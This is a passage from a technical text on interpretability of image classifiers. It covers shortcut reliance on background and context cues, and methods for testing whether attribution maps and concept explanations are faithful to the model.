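To find out how common such strategies were, they developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the relevance maps for a whole class into groups. It shrinks each map to a coarse grid, links it to the maps most like it, and identifies groups with few links to the rest. If the matrix *W* records the links and the diagonal matrix *D* records how many links each map has, then $L = D - W$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate group. Real groups overlap slightly, so SpRAy estimates the number of groups by counting the eigenvalues near zero before a sudden jump.

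The older classifier's "horse" maps formed four groups. One centred on horses with riders, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal these groups, because the tag covers very few pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues blame the small, repetitive training set and the division of images into areas, which lets the classifier put a large weight on a pattern in one corner.

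The classifiers used similar shortcuts for other labels. The older classifier recognised boats by the water, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". The convolutional network relied much more on the objects themselves, but SpRAy showed that it sometimes recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that software had added to make the pictures square. Changing how the software filled those strips strongly affected the network's output.

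### The two-by-two test

The horse and car pictures cover every combination of object and context cue. The table shows what a classifier would output for each combination under four simple strategies.

| Basis of the answer | Object and context | Object only | Context only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the object | yes | yes | no | no |
| the context | yes | no | yes | no |
| either is enough | yes | yes | yes | no |
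| both are needed | yes | no | no | no |

All four strategies give the same answers in the first column, where most ordinary test photographs belong, so a high score on those photographs can't distinguish the strategies. "Object only" shows whether the classifier can recognize the object without the context, and "context only" shows whether the context alone can cause a false report. "Neither" measures how often the classifier answers "yes" when both are absent, which provides a baseline for the other columns. On the edited pictures, the older classifier's answers match the second row.

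Real classifiers usually fall between these rows, so the size of each effect matters. In the invented horse detector, the class score is 1.5 with horse and grass, 0.9 with the horse alone, −0.9 with the grass alone and −1.5 with neither. The horse adds 2.4 with or without grass, and the grass adds 0.6 with or without a horse. In a deep network, the effect of each may depend on whether the other is present, and testing for this requires all four scores.

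Many experiments cover only part of the table. OpenAI, working with researchers at Google, built activation atlases, which are maps of the combinations of neuron activity in a network. One atlas compared the evidence for "frying pan" and "wok". Much of it was shape, since woks are rounder and deeper, but noodles also supported "wok". Adding noodles to a corner of the picture changed the model's answer from "frying pan" to "wok" 45% of the time. This is a "context only" test, and it shows that noodles can outweigh the evidence of the pan. Adding an unrelated patch to the same corner would help show how much of the 45% is due to noodles in particular.

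### Context in object detectors

Some models output an object's location as well as its label. An object detector draws a box around the object, and a segmentation model marks its pixels. Pixel attributions add little for these models, because the attribution map usually resembles the box or outline the model has already produced.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, instead make a separate map for each unit. Their method, L-CRP, adapts concept relevance propagation to these models. The context score of unit *i* for a given label is the average share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object:

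$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\text{positive relevance of unit } i \text{ outside the object in picture } j}{\text{total positive relevance of unit } i \text{ in picture } j}$$

A unit scores 0 if it contributes only through the object and 1 if it contributes only through the surroundings. A unit can have different scores for different labels. For example, one wave-like texture occurs in the water around boats, in birds' feathers and in bed blankets, so it is context for a boat but part of a bird.

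To check the context scores, Dreyer and colleagues replaced backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measured how much each unit's relevance changed. The correlation between this change and the score was 0.69 for L-CRP and 0.25 for Grad-CAM. Scores based on activations reached 0.65 but greatly overestimated the role of context, because a unit for giraffe skin is active on every giraffe in the picture, including those outside the box.

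In one photograph, a detector's report of a frisbee depended partly on units for dogs. Painting the dog out made the detector miss the frisbee. Switching off the dog units lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures that also contained a dog and had almost no effect in pictures without one. The 6% drop is the better guide to how much dogs usually matter, because the missed frisbee is a single example and painting out a dog changes much else in the picture.

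In the same test on people and surfboards, switching off person units affected surfboard detection more than switching off surfboard units affected person detection. In some pictures, switching off three background units made the detector miss the surfboard. In the training data, 97% of the pictures with surfboards also contain a person, but only 5% of those with people contain a surfboard. A detector therefore has few examples from which to learn to recognise a surfboard without a person.

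### Labels that usually appear together

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, looked for such pairs systematically. Their measure of how far label *b* depends on label *z* is a ratio of average predicted probabilities:

$$\text{bias}(b,z) = \frac{\text{average probability of } b \text{ in pictures with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average probability of } b \text{ in pictures with } b \text{ but not } z}$$

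Both averages cover only pictures that contain *b*, so a ratio of 3 would mean that the classifier gives skis, on average, three times the probability when a person is also present. In COCO-Stuff, a dataset with 171 labels, skis appear with a person in 2,209 pictures and without one in 29. Singh and colleagues took the 20 labels with the strongest bias and measured average precision separately for pictures with and without the object that usually appears with them.

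| Training method | Without companion | With companion |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| drop pictures that show both | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| ten times the weight on pictures without the companion | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| penalise overlap between the two labels' heatmaps | 26.4 | 64.9 |
| split the features | 28.8 | 66.0 |

Missing context doesn't explain all of the 41.7-point gap in the first row. Average precision tends to be lower when the target pictures are rare, and Singh and colleagues point out that skateboards without riders also appear from more varied angles. They also chose the labels with the strongest bias.

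The last row is the paper's main proposal, which divides the last layer's activations into two halves. When skis appear without a person, training replaces the second half with recent average values and adjusts only the weights on the first half, so the first half has to learn to recognise skis without a person. For all other pictures, training uses both halves. Heatmaps made from the first half then focused on the object, and those from the second half focused on its context. On pictures of unusual scenes from another dataset, average precision for three labels rose from 42.0 to 52.1.

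The benefit was less clear for attributes of animals, such as "spots". For these, the method raised average precision on pictures without the companion from 19.4 to 20.8, but two of the 20 pairs account for essentially all of that gain. A replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), found no gain for either pair, although it found similarly large gaps in performance between pictures with and without the companion.

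### Swapped backgrounds

Cutting an object out and pasting it elsewhere avoids the search for rare photographs. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet pictures sorted into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle". A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because pasting leaves visible edges and damages the picture. They therefore compared two kinds of pasted picture, one with a background from another picture of the same class and one with a background from a random class. These are the accuracies of two ResNet-50 networks:

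| Training pictures | Original | Same-class background | Random-class background |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| the nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

Pasting alone lowered the first network's accuracy by 13.9 points, and changing the class of the background lowered it by another 6.0. Without the same-class pictures, the whole 19.9-point drop would have looked like reliance on the background. Across all the networks tested, the second drop was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes.

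Networks trained only on backgrounds identified the class about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a classifier report the background's class instead. This is a worst-case figure, because it comes from searching many backgrounds for each object.

Xiao and colleagues also conclude that the classifier needs the background to get about 35% of the pictures right. They counted a picture if the classifier got the original right and the version with a random background wrong. They did not compare this with results on backgrounds from the same class, so the count includes failures caused by the cutting and pasting, and 35% is probably too high.

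Later tests have found the same dependence in newer models. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes into 1,137 scenes whose original object they had painted out. They measured how badly an object matched a scene by comparing the last-layer weights for the object's label with those for the scene's original label, averaged over ten classifiers. In all 35 models they tested, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, and was 9 to 19 points lower for the worst matches than for the best. The decline followed a different pattern when they measured mismatch by word meanings, so it relates to the similarities that classifiers learn.

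The object contributed much more to accuracy than the background did. The models' accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original photographs. Given only the background, six representative models chose the correct label 13.3% of the time on average, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 labels but far below their accuracy with the object present. Some backgrounds, especially scenes of human environments, helped more as their mismatch with the object grew, and Bersch and colleagues do not know why.

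A network can still detect an object against an unfamiliar background. In a group of pictures that one vision transformer misclassified, many patches still supported the correct label, which was among the model's top five guesses for 98.7% of the pictures. Bersch and colleagues raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points with a rule that sometimes replaced the model's first guess with its second, but they chose the rule using the same pictures.

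*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) uses a control like Xiao's in 23,176 pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, keeping each bird's position and size fixed. In three models that match pictures with text, switching between land and water changed the predicted label's lead 1.39 to 1.67 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. Because same-type swaps also had a substantial effect, a large change after a swap is weak evidence that the model relies on land or water specifically.

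### All four cases in models that answer questions

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, so researchers can ask them directly whether an object is present. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, use this to fill in the two-by-two table with real photographs. GPT-4 proposes cues that often accompany an object, and an object detector ranks photographs by how confidently it finds each cue. The researchers then ask the model about the object in the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs, using three wordings of the question, and keep the cue with the largest effect. The table shows how often models answered "yes" on COCO pictures:

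| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The object affects the answer more than the cue does in every model. For GPT-4o-mini, the object raises the rate of "yes" by 66 to 77 percentage points, while the cue raises it by 10 to 20. The cue still makes false reports about eight times as common. Keeping the cue with the largest effect exaggerates these differences, and the cue may differ between the first two columns and the last two. Real photographs also differ in other ways. For example, an object away from its usual setting may be smaller or partly hidden. Four of the models date from 2024, but the newest, Qwen3.5, shows the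 same pattern.

Telling a model to ignore misleading backgrounds did not remove their effect. *HII-DPO* (2026) found that vision-language models of various sizes and designs still falsely reported objects that had been edited out of images. *ReactBench* (2026) distinguishes false reports prompted by a visible object that often appears with the missing one, by an activity that usually involves the missing object, and by the scene alone.

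Such an error may come from the part of the model that produces text rather than the part that processes the picture. *NoLan* (2026) examined pictures where LLaVA-1.5 reported an absent object and found that the model's image encoder, used alone, could usually tell that the object was absent. Hosseini and colleagues, however, trained simple detectors on image encoders' outputs and found that these detectors were about 6 points worse on average at recognising objects without the usual cues. The findings are compatible because an encoder can contain enough information to reject an absent object and still make a present one harder to detect in an unusual setting. An attribution that covers only the image encoder could therefore miss the cause of a false "yes".

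### When context is good evidence

Using context is not a mistake in itself. Suppose that 1% of pictures contain a surfboard, and that a wave is 20 times likelier in pictures with a board than in pictures without one. If a picture shows a wave, the odds of a board are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 20 \approx 0.20$$

which is a probability of about 17%, before anyone has looked for the board. A classifier that ignored the wave would start from 1%.

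The difference matters most when the object is hard to see. Suppose the image also contains a blurred shape that is 30 times more likely to appear with a board than without one, whether or not there is a wave. The probability of a board is about 23% given the shape alone, but about 86% given both the shape and the wave.

In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against calling every link between an object and its background "spurious", and their measurements support this view. They compared classifiers' accuracy on whole pictures with their accuracy on crops around the object. They also tested a rule that chooses between the whole-picture and crop answers based on the classifier's confidence and how clearly a detector finds an object.

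| Test pictures | Classifier | Whole picture | Object crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SigLIP2 | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| fungi | ConvNeXt | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| ImageNet-A, chosen to be difficult | ConvNeXt | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| dog breeds with changed backgrounds | ConvNeXt | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |

Cropping hurts on ordinary pictures and on fungi, many of which grow in particular habitats, but it helps greatly when the background is unusual or misleading. The losses overstate the value of context, because some of them come from crops around the wrong object. The combined rule kept the benefit of context in the first two rows and most of the benefit of cropping in the last two.

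Relying on context is a fault when the classifier gives it too much weight. For a sigmoid classifier with accurate probabilities, the class score is the logarithm of the odds, so the surfboard score starts at −4.6 and a wave should add ln 20, or about 3.0. The result, −1.6, is too low to report a surfboard. A classifier that reported one whenever it detected a wave would be wrong about five times in six.

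Counting the same evidence twice has a similar effect. If "wave" and "sea" always appear together and each adds 3.0, the score rises to 1.4 and the probability to about 80%, even though no board is visible. Each contribution looks reasonable on its own, so someone can see the error only by considering them together.

A correct weight can become wrong when the classifier is used somewhere new. If 80% of pictures with surfboards show a wave and 4% of the others do, the absence of a wave should cut the odds of a board to about a fifth. That is reasonable for general photographs but not for a surf shop, which has many boards and no waves. The source tag is a more extreme case. It was excellent evidence of a horse in both the training and test pictures of PASCAL VOC, but it depended on where the photographs came from and would be useless for finding a horse in a field.

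## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Erasing the source tag from a horse picture confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag, as the relevance map had suggested. Most explanations are never checked this way. People tend to accept a map or a list of named units because it looks sensible, but it can still be false. If the classifier relies on something absurd, a true explanation will look absurd.

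### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a network should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compares the saliency map at each stage with the original. The second shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network has learned nothing general about how pictures relate to labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

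Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. The outlines in its maps came from the picture and the network's design, not from what the network had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no training.

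With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions after randomisation bore no relation to the original signs, but the outline of the object was still visible. The outline remains because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline. For a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, that difference is zero everywhere in the background. The background therefore gets zero attribution whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape appears in the map of any network.

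A failure isn't conclusive, because the result depends on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps for the trained network highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those for a random network. When a picture contains only one object, the maps for both networks may outline it because there is nothing else to outline.

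Passing the test shows that an explanation depends on the weights, but not that it is correct. A correct map with the sign of every attribution reversed would still pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a transformer designed to be interpretable and took the large change in its maps as a sign that they show what the model really sees, a conclusion the test cannot support.

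We can apply the same test to explanations in words. If a program output "mane and legs" for every question about "horse", its answer would sound right for most photographs, but it would be the same for a network with random weights.

### Removing and restoring parts of the picture

Deletion tests check whether the parts that an explanation ranks highest really affect the output. The tester removes patches of the picture in order of importance and records the model's confidence after each step. Insertion starts from an empty picture and restores the patches in the same order. The usual summary is the area under the confidence curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion. (The ski-resort experiment did both with units.)

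Deletion and insertion can lead to different conclusions about the same rankings. Suppose a cat classifier needs to see only one eye. One explanation ranks the left eye first, then the right eye, then the fur, and another puts the fur before the right eye. Only deletion distinguishes them, because the score drops at the second step for the first ranking and at the third for the other, while inserting the left eye restores the full score for both. If the classifier needs both eyes, only insertion distinguishes the rankings.

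Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, found that the order in which patches are deleted changes which of two methods does better. Their method, BiCAM, keeps negative contributions, which many heatmaps discard. When they removed the most important patches of ImageNet pictures first, an older method, AGCAM, did slightly better, with an area of 0.161 against 0.165 (lower is better). When they removed the least important patches first, which should do little damage, BiCAM did better, with 0.548 against 0.530 (higher is better). They subtract the first area from the second to get a single faithfulness score, which is 0.382 for BiCAM and 0.369 for AGCAM. AGCAM is still a slightly better choice for someone who only wants to find the few decisive patches.

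Results also depend on what replaces a deleted patch. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested explanations of a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They compared seven methods on 116 test scans, using four ways of removing a patch. Three of these paint over it. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the picture alone and stops the transformer from using the patch. The table shows the deletion areas for a random order and three of the methods, where lower is better:

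| Order of removal | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were replaced with black, a random order did about as well as the best method. The black value lay far outside the range of any real scan, and the average confidence of 0.35 was close to the one third expected from a three-way classifier with no information. A few black patches probably ruined the prediction wherever they were. Attention masking clearly separated the good methods from chance.

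Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. I think their deletion figures support a narrower conclusion. The same two methods led in every column, with overlapping error ranges, and the main change was whether the test could distinguish any method from chance. The classifier was also right on only 57% of the scans. A bad model can have a faithful explanation, so this doesn't invalidate the comparison, but the results may differ for a better model.

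They also found that a comparison can be unfair when only some of the methods explain a particular label. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for "malignant", while a map of the transformer's attention is the same for every label. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three labels, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.413 of a pure attention method. So at least part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from using a separate map for each label.

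### Good on one network, bad on another

Researchers developed most attribution methods on convolutional networks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (*Does Explainability Transfer?*, 2026) tested whether methods that work well on those networks also work well on transformers. They applied 13 methods to eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures and settings for each. One measure was the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of an attribution map falls inside the box around the object.

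Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation. A random point would score about 0.61. Across all pairs of networks, the correlation between their rankings of the methods averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17. The networks differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million weights, so some of the differences in results may not be due to their design.

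It is very easy to score well in the pointing game when objects are large and central. Measuring the share of the whole map that falls within the object's exact outline gave lower scores. On Swin-B, another transformer, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game but 0.51 on this measure. No method exceeded 0.60 on any network, while a random map would score 0.18.

Neither measure tests faithfulness, because both assume that the network relied on the object. A faithful map for the old classifier that recognised horses by the source tag would score close to zero.

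Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, compared 14 earlier methods on 10 architectures and concluded that none was reliable on every family of transformers. Some methods could not run on certain designs. The pointing scores alone do not prove that conclusion, because LIME, which greys out regions and fits weights to the results, scored at least 0.80 on all ten networks, while the paper's new method, HiLRP, fell to 0.70 on the standard vision transformer.

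Their more important finding is a failure that pointing scores cannot detect. Layer-wise relevance propagation is supposed to divide the class score across the map, so the relevance values should add up to that score. AttnLRP, a version for standard transformers, has no rules for some operations in newer designs. The table shows the results of applying it to those designs anyway. "Sum" is the total relevance as a multiple of the class score, so it should be 1.

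| Network | AttnLRP pointing | AttnLRP sum | HiLRP pointing | HiLRP sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

A map whose scores sum to zero can still peak on the object. HiLRP prevents the sum from collapsing to zero by giving every operation one of four rules, each of which preserves the total. But its maps don't add up to the model's full score either, because the rules it uses near the pixels are only approximate. On EfficientViT-B1, 87% of the score is missing from the map. Better evidence for HiLRP comes from comparing its maps with Shapley values, which were estimated by removing segments from 50 pictures. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation with these values was 0.417 for HiLRP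 and 0.077 for Grad-CAM. On a Swin transformer, the two methods had about the same correlation.

Both papers also found a popular measure, Faithfulness Correlation, to be indistinguishable from noise. It is the correlation, across random sets of pixels, between the total attribution of each set and the change in the output when those pixels are changed. In the 13-method benchmark, the average for every combination of method and network lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test gave no evidence that the methods differed (p = 0.57).

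The settings probably explain much of this. Each trial changed 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the picture, and each picture had only 20 trials. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers typically spread by about 0.23 around zero, and the observed spread was 0.22 to 0.25. The *HiLRP* paper instead gives the robustness of modern transformers to missing patches as the cause, but the averages were just as close to zero for ResNet-50. The benchmark paper is more careful and limits its conclusion to the standard settings.

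The two papers should count as one body of evidence. They have the same first author and most of their pointing scores are identical, although one gives 1,000 pictures as the sample and the other gives 100 for its full comparison. They disagree about why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. *HiLRP* says the network has no final feature map for Grad-CAM to use. In the benchmark, the network did have such a map, and its measured activations were unusually even across the picture. The second explanation is more convincing because it was checked directly.

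### Data with a known answer

Another approach is to create pictures for which the right explanation is known. *FunnyBirds* (2023) provides 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Every bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the generator can redraw it without one of these parts, leaving no black patch in the picture. No species naturally lacks a part, so the altered bird is never a correct example of another species.

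We can know how the pictures were made without knowing which parts a network uses. If the beak alone identifies a species, a network may ignore the wings, and an explanation that mentions wings would be true of the species but false of the network. To find the right answer, we still have to remove the part and measure the score. The invented birds are also an easier test than photographs because the networks learned to ignore the distracting objects in the background, so they provide little evidence of how well a method detects reliance on context.

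Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a misleading cue to the training pictures of one class and then checked that the networks had learned it. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To measure reliance on a cue, they added it to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes and calculated the share that the network now assigned to the cue's class. They used networks with a share above 85% as examples of reliance on the cue, and networks with a share below 10% for every cue as normal ones.

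If the tester knew about the cue, attribution maps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blur. The attribution maps also raised false alarms by highlighting cues in normal networks. Linear concept detectors raised false alarms too, in the later ICON experiments with a microscope lens. When the test pictures did not contain the cue, the explanations did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of network. For pixel maps, this is partly unavoidable, since a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

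### What people do with explanations

An accurate explanation can be too long or too strange to help anyone. Researchers can measure usefulness by asking people to predict the model's answers on new pictures. CRAFT's named concepts helped people do this for one classifier but not for another. Such studies test the explanation and the reader together, and people can predict correctly from a false explanation if it mentions something that usually accompanies the real cause.

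Noticing a fault that nobody has mentioned is a harder task. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. Each participant saw saliency maps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or no explanation. Participants rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend the classifier and gave their reasons. The researchers warned only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious signals.

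None of the three kinds of explanation was effective without the warning, and only TCAV was effective with it, and then only for visible cues. This result gives limited support to named concepts, because someone has to put a cue on the list of concepts before TCAV can test it. TCAV is therefore much better for checking a suspected cue than for finding an unexpected one.

The discovery of the source tag, which nobody had suspected, seems to conflict with this, but those researchers had photographs that contained the tag, and SpRAy compared the maps for the whole class. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common scale for comparing different kinds of explanation on unknown cues and argues, against the general pessimism, that some of them may be effective. Overall, the evidence suggests that people rarely notice an unknown cue by looking at a few explanations, and that a systematic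 search through many pictures has a better chance of finding one.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often read an attribution as an answer to a "what if" question. If "mane" has a large positive share, they expect the score to rise when the mane becomes clearer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference is unsafe for a large class of methods. The theorem makes four assumptions:

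- The attribution is complete, so its shares add up to the output for the picture minus the average output for the baseline.
- It is linear in a particular sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's share depends only on its own function.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any of a rich set of functions, including ones made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

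Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. Now suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the picture, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls". Let specificity be the probability of answering correctly when the first description is true, and sensitivity the same for the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

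$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The attribution therefore guarantees nothing better than a guess.

The proof relies on a complete attribution depending on the output at the baseline, which may be far from the picture. Whatever the function does near the picture, we can change it between there and the baseline to give the attribution any value. For example, suppose a single feature has value 1 in the picture and 0 in the baseline, so that integrated gradients gives $f(1) - f(0)$.

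| Model | *f*(0) | *f*(1) | Attribution | Behaviour near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| 2*x* up to 0.75, then falls at the same rate | 0 | 1 | 1 | falls |
| 2*x* up to 0.5, then constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | constant |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | constant |

The first three models have the same attribution and behave in three different ways near the picture. The last two behave identically there but have different attributions.

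This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained pictures. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the pictures, plain gradients and LIME were also close to guessing. But the picture experiments changed one pixel at a time, and people rarely want to know what a single pixel does. The experiments don't show how well the methods would work on whole regions or named parts.

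The theorem leaves several routes open. A gradient correctly answers questions about sufficiently small changes. Users can also skip the attribution and run the model repeatedly. If the output changes by at most *L* per unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of ε somewhere in an interval of length δ, then *n* random trials succeed with a probability of at least

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

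With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials succeed 92% of the time. The number of trials needed rises steeply with the number of features. The paper estimates that ten features together need about 20,000 trials for a success rate above 90%.

The theorem does not apply to named units in the last layer, because the class score is a weighted sum of their activations. If "mane" contributes 1.8, setting it to zero lowers the score by 1.8. For units in earlier layers, *f* is the rest of the network, which is usually complicated enough for the theorem to apply to integrated gradients. If integrated gradients assigned an early "mane" unit a share of 1.8, that would not show that the score rises with the unit's activation. The theorem does not affect ablation, which measures the change in score directly. It is also irrelevant to whether "mane" is the right name for the unit.

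*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to groups of features can describe some very simple functions of correlated features that attributions giving each feature its own share cannot. This result supports designs like IsoPartFormer, which gives pairs of parts their own terms.

### Faithful to which changes?

A stricter test asks an explanation to predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. COAR's contributions did this moderately well for random ablations that its regression had not seen. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, make such predictions part of the definition of faithfulness. For every change in a stated set, the predicted effect $\hat\Delta$ and the measured effect Δ must satisfy

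$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. Their paper is about text, but the definition works equally well for image classifiers. It means that an explanation is never simply faithful. It is faithful to a model, for certain changes, within a certain error.

Suppose a classifier gives "surfboard" a score of 2 if it detects a board, a wave or both, and 0 otherwise. A photograph shows both. Removing either one has no effect, removing both lowers the score by 2, and adding either one to an empty picture raises it by 2. Here are three explanations that each give the board and the wave a share, with the size of the change that each predicts:

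| Share of board, share of wave | Remove one | Remove both | Add one to an empty picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | **2** | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** |
| measured change | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each explanation makes one correct prediction, shown in bold, and would pass if a researcher ran only that test. Yet the first suggests that the wave is irrelevant, and the third suggests that it is enough on its own. No pair of fixed shares predicts all three columns correctly. A correct explanation has to include the interaction, for example that either object is enough. Checking that the shares add up to the score is an even weaker test, since both splits in the "head" example passed it.

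The description of the change should also state what value replaces a removed part. In the breast MRI study, a patch could be painted black or masked from the transformer's attention, and a map could predict the effect of one change well and the other badly. Madsen and colleagues also require that training has prepared the model for the changed inputs. Their own model is trained on text with many words masked out, so an input with a missing word resembles its training data. Most image classifiers have not been trained on images with parts removed.

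An explanation's wording can be wrong even if its predictions are perfect. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal variable called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation may predict exactly what happens when someone changes the variable, even though the name leaves out gender. This is the same leakage problem that concept bottleneck models have. Detecting it requires a different experiment, which varies gender while keeping the sport the same and checks whether the "sports" variable changes.
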